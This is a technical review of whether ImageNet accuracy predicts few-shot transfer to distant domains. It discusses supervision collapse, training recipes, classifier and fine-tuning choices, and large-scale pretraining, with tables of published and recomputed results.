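These experiments used thousands of training images for each new task. Kornblith and colleagues note that earlier few-shot studies disagreed about whether greater class separation helps. Goldblum and co-workers improved accuracy on miniImageNet by regularizing for greater separation, while Liu and co-workers got better results from a loss that reduced it. MiniImageNet's new classes come from the same collection as its training classes, so Goldblum's result may not apply to more distant tasks.

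### Supervision collapse

In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) described a closely related problem in few-shot learning that they called "supervision collapse", in which a network loses any information it doesn't need for its training task, including information that a later task may require.

They illustrated it with Prototypical Networks, the few-shot method of Snell and colleagues. These networks scored about 50% on held-out ImageNet classes, where chance was roughly 5%. An equivalent classifier trained on those classes could reach about 84%, so the networks had discarded much of the usable information in images of unfamiliar classes.

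Doersch and colleagues then looked up the nearest neighbours of images from held-out classes in feature space, searching both training and held-out classes. Only 5% of the neighbours were from the same class as the query. The network often matched a query with many images from one wrong training class. For example, it matched a screw with buckeyes, which are round brown nuts. One image showed a single buckeye and another a whole pile, so the network had grouped images that looked quite different because they shared a training label.

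The mechanism could explain the poor few-shot results on Fungi and Traffic Signs, although Doersch and colleagues did not measure how much information the network had lost. Mushrooms in the same pretraining class often have differently shaped gills, and the loss falls if the network ignores this difference, even though a new task may depend on it. The same applies to the number printed on a street sign.

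Training that tightens clusters hurts the new task only if it shrinks useful differences between images faster than irrelevant ones. Suppose the centroids of two species are 2 units apart along one feature, and images of each species vary around their centroid with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a bell curve, the nearest-centroid rule gets 84% of images right. Halving both the gap and the standard deviation leaves accuracy unchanged. If the standard deviation halves but the gap shrinks to a quarter of its original size, accuracy drops to 69%.

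The transfer results are stronger evidence than class separation alone. Logistic regression can scale up a feature that has become small, but it still did much worse on the tightly clustered features, so the useful differences had become harder to recover, not just smaller.

### The recipes behind the few-shot comparison

Training recipes might explain the results that Luo and colleagues reported in 2023. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists the ImageNet accuracy of every checkpoint in its image library, torchvision. Many architectures have two versions trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an original and an update. The table compares their listed accuracies with those that Luo and colleagues measured.

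| Model | Measured by Luo and colleagues | Original weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-L | 72.91% | 74.04% | 75.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.27% | 76.13% | 80.86% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.73% | 78.31% | 82.28% |
| RegNetY-32GF | 79.79% | 80.88% | 83.37% |
| ViT-B | 80.74% | 81.07% | none |
| Swin-B | 83.00% | 83.58% | none |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.35% | 84.06% | none |

All 35 measured accuracies are between 0.2 and 1.9 points below those of the original weights. Small differences in image resizing and cropping could explain these gaps. The updated ResNet and RegNet weights are several points too accurate to match the measurements, so Luo and colleagues almost certainly tested the originals.

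However, "original" means different things for different families. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the old recipe for ResNet-50, which ran for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) with random crops and flips as the only augmentation and no label smoothing. The new recipe runs for 600 epochs and adds label smoothing, Mixup (which blends two images and their labels) and CutMix (which pastes part of one image onto another and mixes the labels to match). It also distorts images more strongly, erases random patches and averages the weights over the course of training.

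ConvNeXt never had weights from the old recipe. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext* states that its weights come from a modified version of the new one. Swin and ViT also came with newer recipes, which include label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. In the 2023 comparison, the nine models from these three families therefore had newer recipes, and the other 26 had older ones. No architecture appears with both, so the comparison can't separate the effects of recipe and architecture.

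Training recipes account for much of the apparent progress on ImageNet. ConvNeXt-T is about the same size as ResNet-50 and scores 6.4 points higher on ImageNet than ResNet-50 with its original weights. The new recipe alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.7 points, about three quarters of that gap. If gains from training don't improve frozen features, most of the gap is little help in predicting how the two models will transfer.

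One rough check is to split the 35 models by training recipe and calculate the correlations within each group. The figures below are new calculations from the published few-shot scores.

| Few-shot dataset | All 35 models | 26 with older recipes | 9 with newer recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine | 0.19 | 0.71 | −0.82 |
| Fungi | −0.38 | 0.55 | −0.63 |
| Quick Draw | 0.49 | 0.29 | −0.57 |
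| Omniglot | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Traffic Signs | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.77 |

Among the models with older recipes, ImageNet accuracy predicts average few-shot accuracy well and accuracy on Fungi moderately well, which fits the third view. The correlations are lower on the other three datasets, which also fits the cautious version of the case for a link.

The split doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training recipe, because it removes three architectures along with the newer recipes. It also removes every model above 80% on ImageNet, and the older recipes differ somewhat between families.

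### What the recipe doesn't explain

The last column of the table counts against the third view, that ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer whenever recipes are similar. On that view, the correlation should be positive among the nine newer models, but it is −0.82. Nine models from three families are not much evidence, but the trend also appears within families. The largest Swin and ConvNeXt models have lower few-shot averages than the smallest.

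The same happens with an old recipe, where ResNet-152 beats ResNet-18 on ImageNet but not on few-shot tasks. Larger networks may also cluster the ImageNet classes more tightly under a given recipe, in which case class separation would still explain the result. Measuring R² for these checkpoints would show whether they do.

ConvNeXt's weakness is also hard to attribute to its recipe alone. Swin and ViT have similar recipes, yet both average more than two points higher at few-shot classification. On Fungi, Swin-T beats ConvNeXt-T by almost nine points, although the two are nearly the same size. The three recipes are not identical, so some detail of ConvNeXt's training could still be responsible.

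A fairer comparison would train both architectures with one recipe. OpenMixup's *Mixup ImageNet Benchmarks* shows that this is practical by training small versions of ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt with the same mixup and CutMix settings. If ConvNeXt still fell behind on few-shot tasks after such training, the architecture would be the more likely cause.

Much of the new recipe may also have little effect on class separation. Kornblith and colleagues (2020) added AutoAugment, a set of learned image distortions, to training with four of their losses. With softmax, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% but barely changed class separation, which went from 0.349 to 0.353. With cosine softmax, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.3% and separation fell slightly, from 0.641 to 0.632. Augmentation therefore improves ImageNet accuracy in a different way from the losses. The paper does not report how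 the augmented networks transferred, so augmentation could still affect features in ways that R² doesn't capture.

Label smoothing has the clearest record of harm of any part of the new recipe, and it contributes little to the ImageNet gain. In PyTorch's step-by-step account for ResNet-50, label smoothing added 0.3 points, mixup and CutMix together added 0.4, and weight averaging added 0.25. Longer training added 1.8, but according to PyTorch this figure is overstated because a long schedule helps only in combination with strong augmentation.

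Weight averaging is unlikely to be the cause, since Kornblith and colleagues used it for every network in both of their studies, including those with the best features. Mixup and CutMix are harder to judge because they change the images, as other augmentation does, but also soften the labels, as label smoothing does.

Label smoothing may hurt few-shot accuracy less than the logistic regression results suggest. Kornblith and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which, like the nearest-centroid rule, compares distances between features. With that classifier, label smoothing lowered accuracy on cars by only 1.6 points, against 5.5 with logistic regression, and raised it slightly on birds. Cosine softmax still lowered accuracy on cars by 9.9 points. So strong clustering hurts both kinds of classifier, but the mild clustering from label smoothing probably can't explain a deficit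 as large as ConvNeXt's on Fungi.

### Changing the training and keeping the architecture

In a separate experiment on the same nine datasets, Luo and colleagues held the architecture fixed and compared several ways of training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A nearest-centroid classifier averaged 79.0% on 5-way 5-shot tasks after ordinary softmax training and 68.4% after training on practice few-shot tasks, as in a Prototypical Network. That 10.6-point gap is almost twice the 5.5-point range among all 35 supervised checkpoints. Training can therefore matter more than architecture, though switching from softmax to few-shot training is a bigger change than switching from an older recipe to a newer one.

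They also tested two versions of ViT-B, one with ordinary softmax training and the other with DeiT, a recipe for training vision transformers on ImageNet without extra data. The two scored 80.7% and 80.6% on 5-shot tasks, but on 1-shot tasks the DeiT version was about three points worse with every adaptation method. The effect of a recipe can therefore depend on the number of examples, and a tie on 5-shot tasks doesn't show that two sets of features are equally good.

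In a third pair, BiT-S averaged 79.8%, 0.9 points more than the standard ResNet-50. BiT-S changes the normalization layers as well as the training, so the recipe may not have caused the difference.

For networks trained on ImageNet alone, the obvious experiment is to test ResNet-50's original and updated weights on the 2023 tasks. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) provides more weights to test. It kept the plain ResNet-50 design and changed only the training, using recipes of 100, 300 and 600 epochs and replacing softmax cross-entropy with a loss that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. In the 2020 experiments, a loss of that kind raised class separation from 0.349 to 0.427 and lowered accuracy on cars by 4.2 points, so these recipes might raise ImageNet accuracy without improving frozen features.

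If the updated ResNet-50 gained 4.7 points on ImageNet but nothing on few-shot tasks, the training recipe would be enough to explain much of the mismatch. If its few-shot accuracy also rose, the newer architectures would become a more likely cause. The same test with RegNetY-32GF would be even more useful. Its updated weights reach 83.4% on ImageNet, almost the same as Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, so the test would compare old and new architectures at similar ImageNet accuracy and with broadly similar training.

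## Does the way the new classifier is fitted change the answer?

The strongest few-shot evidence against ImageNet accuracy as a predictor all comes from one adaptation method, the nearest-centroid classifier. Luo and colleagues thought this choice was safe because they had concluded that the adaptation method does not affect the ranking of backbones. But if newer training recipes remove useful detail only from the last layers, another method might recover it from elsewhere in the network and change the ranking.

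### What each method can change

A nearest-centroid classifier learns only the average of each class. It treats every feature as equally important, so one that varies widely within a class can drown out one that separates the classes. Logistic regression can weight the features differently. It gives class $k$ the probability

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_k^\top f(x)+b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top f(x)+b_j)}$$

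and adjusts the weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ until the support images get high probabilities for their correct classes.

Suppose the two support images of class A have features (0, 0) and (8, 0), and those of class B have (2, 2) and (10, 2). The centroids are (4, 0) and (6, 2). The image at (8, 0) is closer to B's centroid and the one at (2, 2) is closer to A's, so the centroid rule misclassifies two of the four support images. Logistic regression can ignore the first feature and place the boundary where the second equals 1, which classifies all four correctly.

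With one image per class, the support set contains no information about how features vary within a class. In a two-class task, logistic regression then produces essentially the same boundary as the centroid rule, halfway between the two images. Logistic regression should therefore help more on 5-shot than on 1-shot tasks.

Neither method can use information that is missing from the feature vector. If a backbone gives the same vector to a 30 km/h sign and a 50 km/h sign, a classifier that sees only this vector must give both the same label. Fine-tuning can separate them because it also changes $f$, adjusting every layer to reduce the error on the support images. If the early layers still respond to the shapes of the digits, small changes to later layers can carry that detail through to the feature vector. This may be why the choice of pretraining loss hardly mattered once Kornblith and colleagues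 fine-tuned their networks.

Luo and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning made very small adjustments across the network's layers. These adjustments reshaped the high-level features without the overfitting one might expect from so few images.

### Scores with and without fine-tuning

In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested several supervised ImageNet backbones with different adaptation methods on five-way tasks from the same nine datasets as their centroid comparison. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5 points. BiT-S and DeiT are the alternative training methods for ResNet-50 and ViT-B described earlier.

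| Backbone | Centroid, 5-shot | Logistic regression, 5-shot | Fine-tuning, 5-shot | Centroid, 1-shot | Logistic regression, 1-shot | Fine-tuning, 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.96 | 79.57 | 84.92 | 62.88 | 62.90 | 65.87 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-S) | 79.84 | 79.97 | 86.40 | 62.95 | 63.15 | 67.05 |
| Swin-B | 80.06 | 81.04 | 88.16 | 64.46 | 64.38 | 69.12 |
| ViT-B (DeiT) | 80.62 | 81.68 | 87.62 | 64.62 | 64.43 | 69.12 |
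| ViT-B | 80.65 | 81.13 | 88.48 | 67.61 | 67.56 | 72.14 |

Logistic regression adds at most 1.1 points on 5-shot tasks and makes almost no difference on 1-shot tasks. Fine-tuning adds 6 to 8 points on 5-shot tasks and 3 to 5 on 1-shot tasks, where it has only five images to learn from.

Switching from centroids to fine-tuning helps the transformers more than the standard ResNet-50. On 5-shot tasks, Swin-B's lead over ResNet-50 grows from 1.1 to 3.2 points and ViT-B's from 1.7 to 3.6. The change is larger when measured in odds. Swin-B's odds of a correct answer are 7% higher than ResNet-50's with centroids and 32% higher with fine-tuning. For ViT-B, the increase is from 11% to 36%. On 1-shot tasks, Swin-B's lead grows from 1.6 to about 3.3 points and ViT-B's from 4.7 to 6.3.

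Both transformers also beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so fine-tuning strengthens the link between ImageNet accuracy and few-shot accuracy in this comparison. But ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict the order of the two transformers. Swin-B was 2.3 points ahead of ViT-B on ImageNet in the 35-model comparison, but it scores lower than the standard ViT-B in every column of the table.

### Is the ranking independent of the adaptation method?

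Luo and colleagues describe training and adaptation methods as "completely uncorrelated", by which they mean that changing one does not affect how the options for the other rank. In their definition, training method $a$ ranks no higher than $b$ if, for every adaptation method $i$,

$$\text{Avg}(a,i)-\text{CI}(a,i) < \text{Avg}(b,i)+\text{CI}(b,i),$$

where Avg is the average accuracy and CI is its margin of error. In other words, $a$ must never be clearly ahead of $b$. Training and adaptation are independent if a single order of this kind exists for all the training methods, and another for all the adaptation methods.

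They tested this on 25 combinations of training method, training data and architecture, and report that the condition holds. It mostly does, but there are exceptions, including a ResNet-50 trained on few-shot tasks from ImageNet, as in a Prototypical Network. With fine-tuning, it scores 78.4%, compared with 76.8% for a smaller ResNet-12 trained with a method called FEAT. With TSA, which trains small modules inserted into the network, the ResNet-50 scores 74.2% and the ResNet-12 76.0%. The margins of error are 0.4 points, so both differences are clear and neither order meets the definition.

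A more serious limitation is that when two backbones tie with the centroid classifier, either can win by any amount after fine-tuning without breaking the rule. ResNet-18 and Swin-B tie at 79.3% in the 35-model comparison, so we cannot use the rule to predict which is better after fine-tuning.

The correlation can change even when the models' few-shot ranking stays the same, because Pearson's coefficient also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose three models have ImageNet accuracies of 70, 80 and 84%. They score 79, 82 and 79.5% on few-shot tasks with centroids, and 80, 88.5 and 88% with fine-tuning. Their few-shot ranking is the same with both methods, but the correlation with ImageNet accuracy is 0.39 with centroids and 0.94 with fine-tuning.

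The 25 combinations are also much more varied than the public checkpoints people usually choose between. Their centroid scores range from 51% for a four-layer network trained on miniImageNet to 83% for a ViT trained on 400 million captioned images. Gaps this large are likely to remain under a different adaptation method, but the 35 supervised checkpoints are all within 5.5 points of each other.

This test omits DenseNet, RegNet, VGG, MobileNet and, most importantly, ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt-B trails ResNet-50 by 2.0 points in the centroid comparison but clearly won with fine-tuning in the 2026 study, which should not happen under the independence claim. Different tasks may explain part of that reversal, but it is so large that it is unsafe to assume the centroid rankings apply to fine-tuning.

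### Fine-tuning matters more in distant domains

Fine-tuning helped a ResNet-12 that Luo and colleagues trained on miniImageNet much more outside its training domain than within it. On 5-shot tasks with new miniImageNet classes, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80.0% with centroids to 80.8%. On the nine other datasets, it raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 74.9%.

In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues found that the advantage of fine-tuning grew with the total number of support images. Spreading the same total over more or fewer classes made little difference.

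Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, found similarly large gains by combining fine-tuning with centroids. At each step, they compute class centroids from the support images, make randomly distorted copies of those images, and update the whole backbone to match each copy to the right centroid. The final classifier still uses the nearest centroid, but the features have adapted to the new task.

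The test used a small ViT pretrained on ImageNet without labels and then trained on few-shot tasks made from ImageNet. On the other nine datasets in Meta-Dataset, fine-tuning raised its average accuracy from 67.7% to 77.9%. The datasets with gains included Omniglot, Quick Draw and Traffic Signs.

This supports the idea that frozen features are a poor measure of what a backbone can do in distant domains. It doesn't show whether ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer better with fine-tuning, because Hu and colleagues did not fine-tune a range of supervised backbones.

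### Learning rates and computing time

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step. A new classifier usually starts from random weights and needs large steps, but large steps in the backbone can destroy useful features. Researchers had often used the same rate for both. Luo and colleagues found that separate rates improved accuracy considerably, usually with a much smaller rate for the backbone.

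They think this partly explains why the original Meta-Dataset study found that fine-tuning overfitted badly on small support sets. That study also used different backbones for different adaptation methods, so it did not compare the methods fairly.

The best learning rates vary widely even between similar tasks. Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one small ViT on ten 1-shot tasks, all made from the same satellite images. The best rate for the classifier was between 1,000 and 40,000 times the best rate for the backbone, depending on the task. On a single task, changing the settings moved accuracy from around 20% to more than 60%.

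A poorly chosen learning rate can make fine-tuning worse than leaving the backbone unchanged. Hu and colleagues tested a ViT meta-trained on eight of Meta-Dataset's ten datasets. Fine-tuning it with a single learning rate of 0.01 lowered its average accuracy from 78.4% to 76.1%, whereas choosing a rate for each dataset raised it to 83.1%. They chose those rates using five extra labelled tasks per dataset, which someone with only a handful of labelled images would not have.

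The 2023 fine-tuning scores have a similar weakness, because Luo and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation data, mostly from the same datasets. The 2026 study did not rely on such data, and the newer backbones still had a large lead over ResNet-50, so careful tuning is unlikely to be the only reason for that lead.

Fine-tuning is also slow. According to Luo and colleagues, a nearest-centroid classifier or logistic regression usually handles a task within a second, while fine-tuning takes from several minutes to several hours, depending on the size of the support set. Even at one minute each, fine-tuning all 630,000 combinations of model and task in the 35-model comparison would take about 14 months on a single GPU, which helps explain why large comparisons tend to freeze the backbone.

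### Recovering detail from a frozen backbone

If fine-tuning works by recovering detail from earlier layers, a classifier that uses those layers directly should get some of the same benefit. Xu and colleagues' multi-instance classifier uses them this way. It also builds a separate summary of each class for every query, because some support images may be less relevant than others.

ResNet-50 has four main blocks of layers. Xu and colleagues kept the backbone frozen and compared classifiers that read only the last block with classifiers that read the last two. The table gives accuracy in percent. The scores are lower than in the five-way comparisons because the tasks have up to 50 classes.

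| Dataset | Centroid, last block | Centroid, last two blocks | Multi-instance, last block | Multi-instance, last two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 50.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 73.2 |
| Traffic Signs | 49.7 | 49.3 | 62.9 | 74.8 |
| Quick Draw | 57.2 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 70.3 |
| Fungi | 44.9 | 47.5 | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Birds | 81.0 | 75.9 | 86.4 | 86.7 |

With the multi-instance classifier, adding the second-to-last block gains about 12 points on Omniglot and Traffic Signs but only 0.3 on Birds. That block must contain information about characters and road signs that is missing from the last block or hard to use there. Adding it does not improve the centroid classifier on Traffic Signs, so the classifier must also be able to use the extra information.

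The choice of classifier also changes how backbones compare. With a cosine classifier, which scores each class by the angle between its weights and the features, DenseNet-161 averages 68.8% and RegNetY-1.6GF 64.3%. With the multi-instance classifier, they score 77.2% and 77.4%. On Aircraft, DenseNet's lead shrinks from 17.1 points to 1.0.

This comparison is relevant to training recipes because Xu and colleagues used PyTorch's updated weights for RegNetY and its original weights for DenseNet. The two models were nearly tied in the 2023 centroid comparison, which almost certainly used original weights for both. The newer recipe may therefore have made RegNetY's final features less useful for new classes while preserving the detail in the block before. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies used different tasks and classifiers.

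A classifier that uses more of a backbone's information can favour the older design. ResNet-50 scores lower than a small ViT trained with DeiT when the classifier uses centroids (62.7% against 64.4%), but higher with the multi-instance classifier (78.3% against 76.8%).

### Comparisons with more model families

*A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (Hergenröther and Orvieto, 2025) compares a wider range of architectures on full training sets, including VMamba and MambaVision, which are based on Mamba, a newer alternative to attention. The table shows the base-size models' accuracy on textures. Visual prompting learns a pattern to add to every input image and a mapping from ImageNet's classes to the new ones, without changing the network. LoRA fine-tunes the network through small additions to its weights. The correlations in the last row were calculated for this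 report.

| Model | ImageNet top-1 | Visual prompting | Linear classifier | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 84.5 | 68.5 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| MambaVision | 84.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 84.1 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 73.2 | 76.6 |
| VMamba | 83.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| DeiT | 81.8 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| ViT | 81.1 | 62.1 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
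| Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

ViT ranks last with visual prompting and second with each of the other three methods. ConvNeXt ranks first with visual prompting and fifth with full fine-tuning. Six models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely, but the changes in order show that a ranking from one adaptation method may not hold for another. They also show that fine-tuning doesn't always produce a strong link with ImageNet accuracy.

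The link also varies between datasets. Across the 11 models that Hergenröther and Orvieto tested with visual prompting, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.60 with average accuracy over eight datasets, but at −0.23 with accuracy on traffic signs. All 11 models have ImageNet accuracies between 81.1% and 84.5%, a range narrow enough for small differences to affect the result.

X-ray results suggest that ConvNeXt's problem with frozen features does not carry over to fine-tuning in every distant domain. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports that ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B on adult chest X-rays with full fine-tuning, and that LoRA did not narrow the gap. However, the study trained these models on large medical datasets, not on a few images per class.

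None of these studies fine-tunes all eight model families on few-shot tasks with mushrooms, road signs, sketches and handwritten characters. Goldblum and colleagues fine-tuned many families, but their classification datasets include none of those four subjects. The 2026 study by Luo and colleagues comes closest, but it has too few comparable supervised backbones. So it is still unclear whether ImageNet accuracy predicts fine-tuned few-shot accuracy across all eight families.

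## Do larger models and more pretraining data help on distant domains?

The link between ImageNet accuracy and few-shot transfer may be weak only in models trained on relatively little data. The supervised checkpoints in the 2023 comparison were trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a small dataset by current standards. A larger network trained on far more images might also handle road signs and handwritten characters. Increasing model size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since larger models in the same ImageNet-trained family often did no better with frozen features. But those models were all trained on the same photographs, so their results don't test the effect of increasing model size and data together.

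### More classes or more images per class

Luo and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of enlarging a pretraining set. They trained ResNet-18 on random subsets of ImageNet, varying either the number of images in each of the 1,000 classes or the number of classes. They drew five subsets at each size and tested the frozen networks on 18 datasets with a nearest-centroid classifier.

With only half of ImageNet, supervised networks do clearly better when trained on half the images from all 1,000 classes than on all the images from 500 classes, although both options leave about 640,000 images. Adding images to each class soon stopped helping, while adding classes kept reducing the average few-shot error up to the full 1,000 classes.

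The second trend follows a power law. If $C$ is the number of pretraining classes and $E$ the average few-shot error, then

$$E = a\,C^{-b}, \qquad \log E = \log a - b\log C,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The logarithms of the two quantities therefore lie on a falling straight line, and their measured correlation was −0.999. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of classes removes the same share of the remaining error. If going from 125 to 250 classes cut the error from 40% to 36%, going to 500 would cut it to 32.4% and going to 1,000 would cut it to 29.2%.

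Luo and colleagues suggest that extra images of a class help a network recognize that class, but do less to help it tell unfamiliar classes apart. ImageNet accuracy measures only the first ability, so more images per class could raise it without improving few-shot learning. The researchers did not track both measures together in this experiment.

The correlation of −0.999 is for the average over nine datasets, and not every dataset follows the trend. On Omniglot and on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, few-shot error fell at first and then rose as the pretraining set grew, whether in classes or in images. Omniglot is not especially hard, since a simple Prototypical Network trained on some of its characters makes almost no mistakes on the others. Luo and colleagues infer that what the network learns from ImageNet increasingly differs from what these two datasets require.

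Luo and colleagues' measure of distribution shift doesn't explain why ISIC and Omniglot behave differently from the other datasets. ISIC has the largest shift (0.205), but Omniglot has a smaller one than Traffic Signs and about the same as Birds. They report no such reversal on Traffic Signs, Birds, Fungi or Quick Draw.

ResNet-18 is also a small network, and it may have lacked the capacity to learn hundreds of kinds of animals and objects while keeping features that suit pen strokes. If so, a larger network might avoid the reversal.

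### Accuracy levels off in much larger models

Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, studied scale using more than 4,800 experiments that other researchers had run for various purposes, with networks of 10 million to 10 billion parameters. Of these experiments, 2,974 used ViTs, 1,593 used MLP-Mixers (which use fully connected layers instead of attention to combine image patches) and 249 used ResNets. The pretraining data was either ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) or Google's JFT collection (303 million images in 18,000 classes).

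The few-shot tests trained a linear classifier on top of each frozen network, using 1 to 25 images per class. The 25 tasks included flowers, birds, satellite images, tissue slides and computer-generated scenes, but not Fungi, Traffic Signs, Quick Draw or Omniglot.

In this study, "pretraining accuracy" means accuracy on JFT or ImageNet-21k, not ImageNet top-1 accuracy. The study used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as one of the 25 new tasks. It therefore tests the broader question of whether a network that does better on its own pretraining classes also does better on other tasks.

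Up to a point, it does. As pretraining accuracy rose, accuracy on most tasks rose too, but then levelled off well below 100%. Abnar and colleagues call this saturation and model it as

$$e_{\text{new}} = k\,(e_{\text{pre}})^{\alpha} + e_{\text{IR}},$$

where $e_{\text{pre}}$ is the error on the pretraining classes, $e_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each task. The last term, $e_{\text{IR}}$, is the error that would remain even if the network made no mistakes on its pretraining classes.

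Suppose $k$ is 0.8, $\alpha$ is 2 and $e_{\text{IR}}$ is 0.10. Cutting the pretraining error from 60% to 50% lowers the error on the new task from 38.8% to 30.0%, a drop of 8.8 points. Cutting the pretraining error from 40% to 30% lowers the error on the new task by only 5.6 points, and no improvement in pretraining can bring that error below 10%.

Ambiguous images make some error unavoidable on any task, but they can't explain all of the remaining error in the fitted curves, because that error changed with the pretraining dataset and the number of examples per class. Abnar and colleagues also saw saturation when they plotted log odds, the scale on which Kornblith and colleagues had found a straight line in 2018. They suspect that the earlier study covered too narrow a range of accuracies to reveal the curve.

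The exact ceilings are less certain than the levelling off. To check their curves, Abnar and colleagues fitted them to models with pretraining accuracies below 45% and correctly predicted the results of models between 45% and 50%. But each ceiling is the predicted transfer accuracy at 100% pretraining accuracy, far beyond any of these models.

The formula also can't describe the Omniglot results, where more pretraining data eventually hurt performance. With positive $k$ and $\alpha$, a lower pretraining error never raises the error on the new task. Saturation would only mean that further gains in pretraining stop helping.

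In a smaller set of controlled experiments, Abnar and colleagues varied the share of JFT used for pretraining from 2% to 100%, ViT size from 9 million to 324 million parameters, and training length from 7 to 21 epochs. For each task, all three changes moved the results along the same curve. At a given pretraining accuracy, it made little difference whether that accuracy came from a larger network, more data or longer training. Switching from one kind of scaling to another is therefore unlikely to help on a task where the curve has flattened.

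### Why the best pretraining accuracy need not transfer best

The fitted curve describes the best models at each level of pretraining accuracy, and many models fell well below it. Abnar and colleagues found many pairs of models in which the one with much higher pretraining accuracy did worse on the new task. The best model also varied by task, even among models with similar pretraining accuracy.

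The models with the highest few-shot accuracy on ImageNet were close to the best available on several tasks, but not on all of them. The gap between them and the best models narrowed as pretraining accuracy rose, which is some evidence that scale helps. However, these are few-shot scores for networks pretrained on other data, so they are only indirect evidence about the usual ImageNet ranking.

Abnar and colleagues traced some of the early saturation to the last layers by training few-shot classifiers on features from different depths of a ViT. The last layer was best for tasks similar to the pretraining data, such as ImageNet. For satellite images of land use and microscope images of colorectal tissue, where accuracy levelled off early, an earlier layer did as well or better. On the tissue images, features from the fifth or sixth layer beat those from the last layer. Improvements to the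 final layers may therefore raise pretraining accuracy without helping on such tasks.

Raising weight decay on the head, the network's final layer, beyond the best level for JFT lowered JFT accuracy but improved accuracy on some new tasks, especially with few examples. Abnar and colleagues measured the margin between the correct class and the others at different depths. With more weight decay, this margin shrank at the head and grew in the layer before it. Few-shot methods discard the head, so they benefit when the earlier layers separate the classes better.

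This seems to contradict the 2020 experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, in which extra weight decay on the final layer made the features worse for cars and food. The pretraining classes may explain the difference. Abnar and colleagues found that strong weight decay on the head suited tasks on which models ranked in a similar order to their ranking on JFT, while less similar tasks needed less of it. Learning features that contain more information about the pretraining classes presumably helps only when the new task can use that information. JFT has 18 times as many classes as ordinary ImageNet, so information about its classes should be useful for more tasks.

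### Big Transfer on Meta-Dataset

Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues provide the best evidence on mushrooms, signs, sketches and characters in *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (NeurIPS 2021). They combined Meta-Dataset with VTAB, a transfer benchmark of 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each, so that researchers could compare transfer learning and meta-learning methods.

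Their main transfer method was Big Transfer (BiT), which pretrains ResNets with modified normalization layers and then fine-tunes all their weights. The largest network they tested, ResNet-101x3, has 101 layers and is three times the usual width. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark*, contains the full scores. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the average covers eight Meta-Dataset sources.

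| Network | Pretraining data | Omniglot | Quick Draw | Fungi | Traffic Signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 72.7 | 66.3 | 53.9 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 68.0 | 66.6 | 59.4 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-101x3 | ImageNet | 72.4 | 65.1 | 60.7 | 76.2 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-101x3 | ImageNet-21k | 78.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-50 | JFT | 69.4 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 66.2 | 74.1 |
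| ResNet-101x3 | JFT | 76.5 | 71.3 | 62.6 | 69.1 | 79.4 |

All six networks received images 224 pixels wide. Dumoulin and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 at 126 pixels, where it averaged 68.0%. ResNet-101x3 scored 7.0 points higher than that, but about half of the gain comes from the higher resolution. On Traffic Signs, the higher resolution added 5.9 points for ResNet-18, and then switching to ResNet-101x3 added only 0.8.

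With ImageNet pretraining, the largest network beats the smallest by 6.8 points on Fungi, 9.8 on everyday objects (MSCOCO) and 3.8 on Birds. On Omniglot, Quick Draw and Traffic Signs, the two are within 1.3 points of each other.

Dumoulin and colleagues write that larger models do worse on Omniglot. The score does drop from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, but ResNet-101x3 scores almost as high as ResNet-18. They tested the BiT models on only 60 tasks per dataset, so the scores for these four domains have margins of error of about 4 to 5 points. It is therefore safer to conclude that larger models do not improve on Omniglot than that they do worse.

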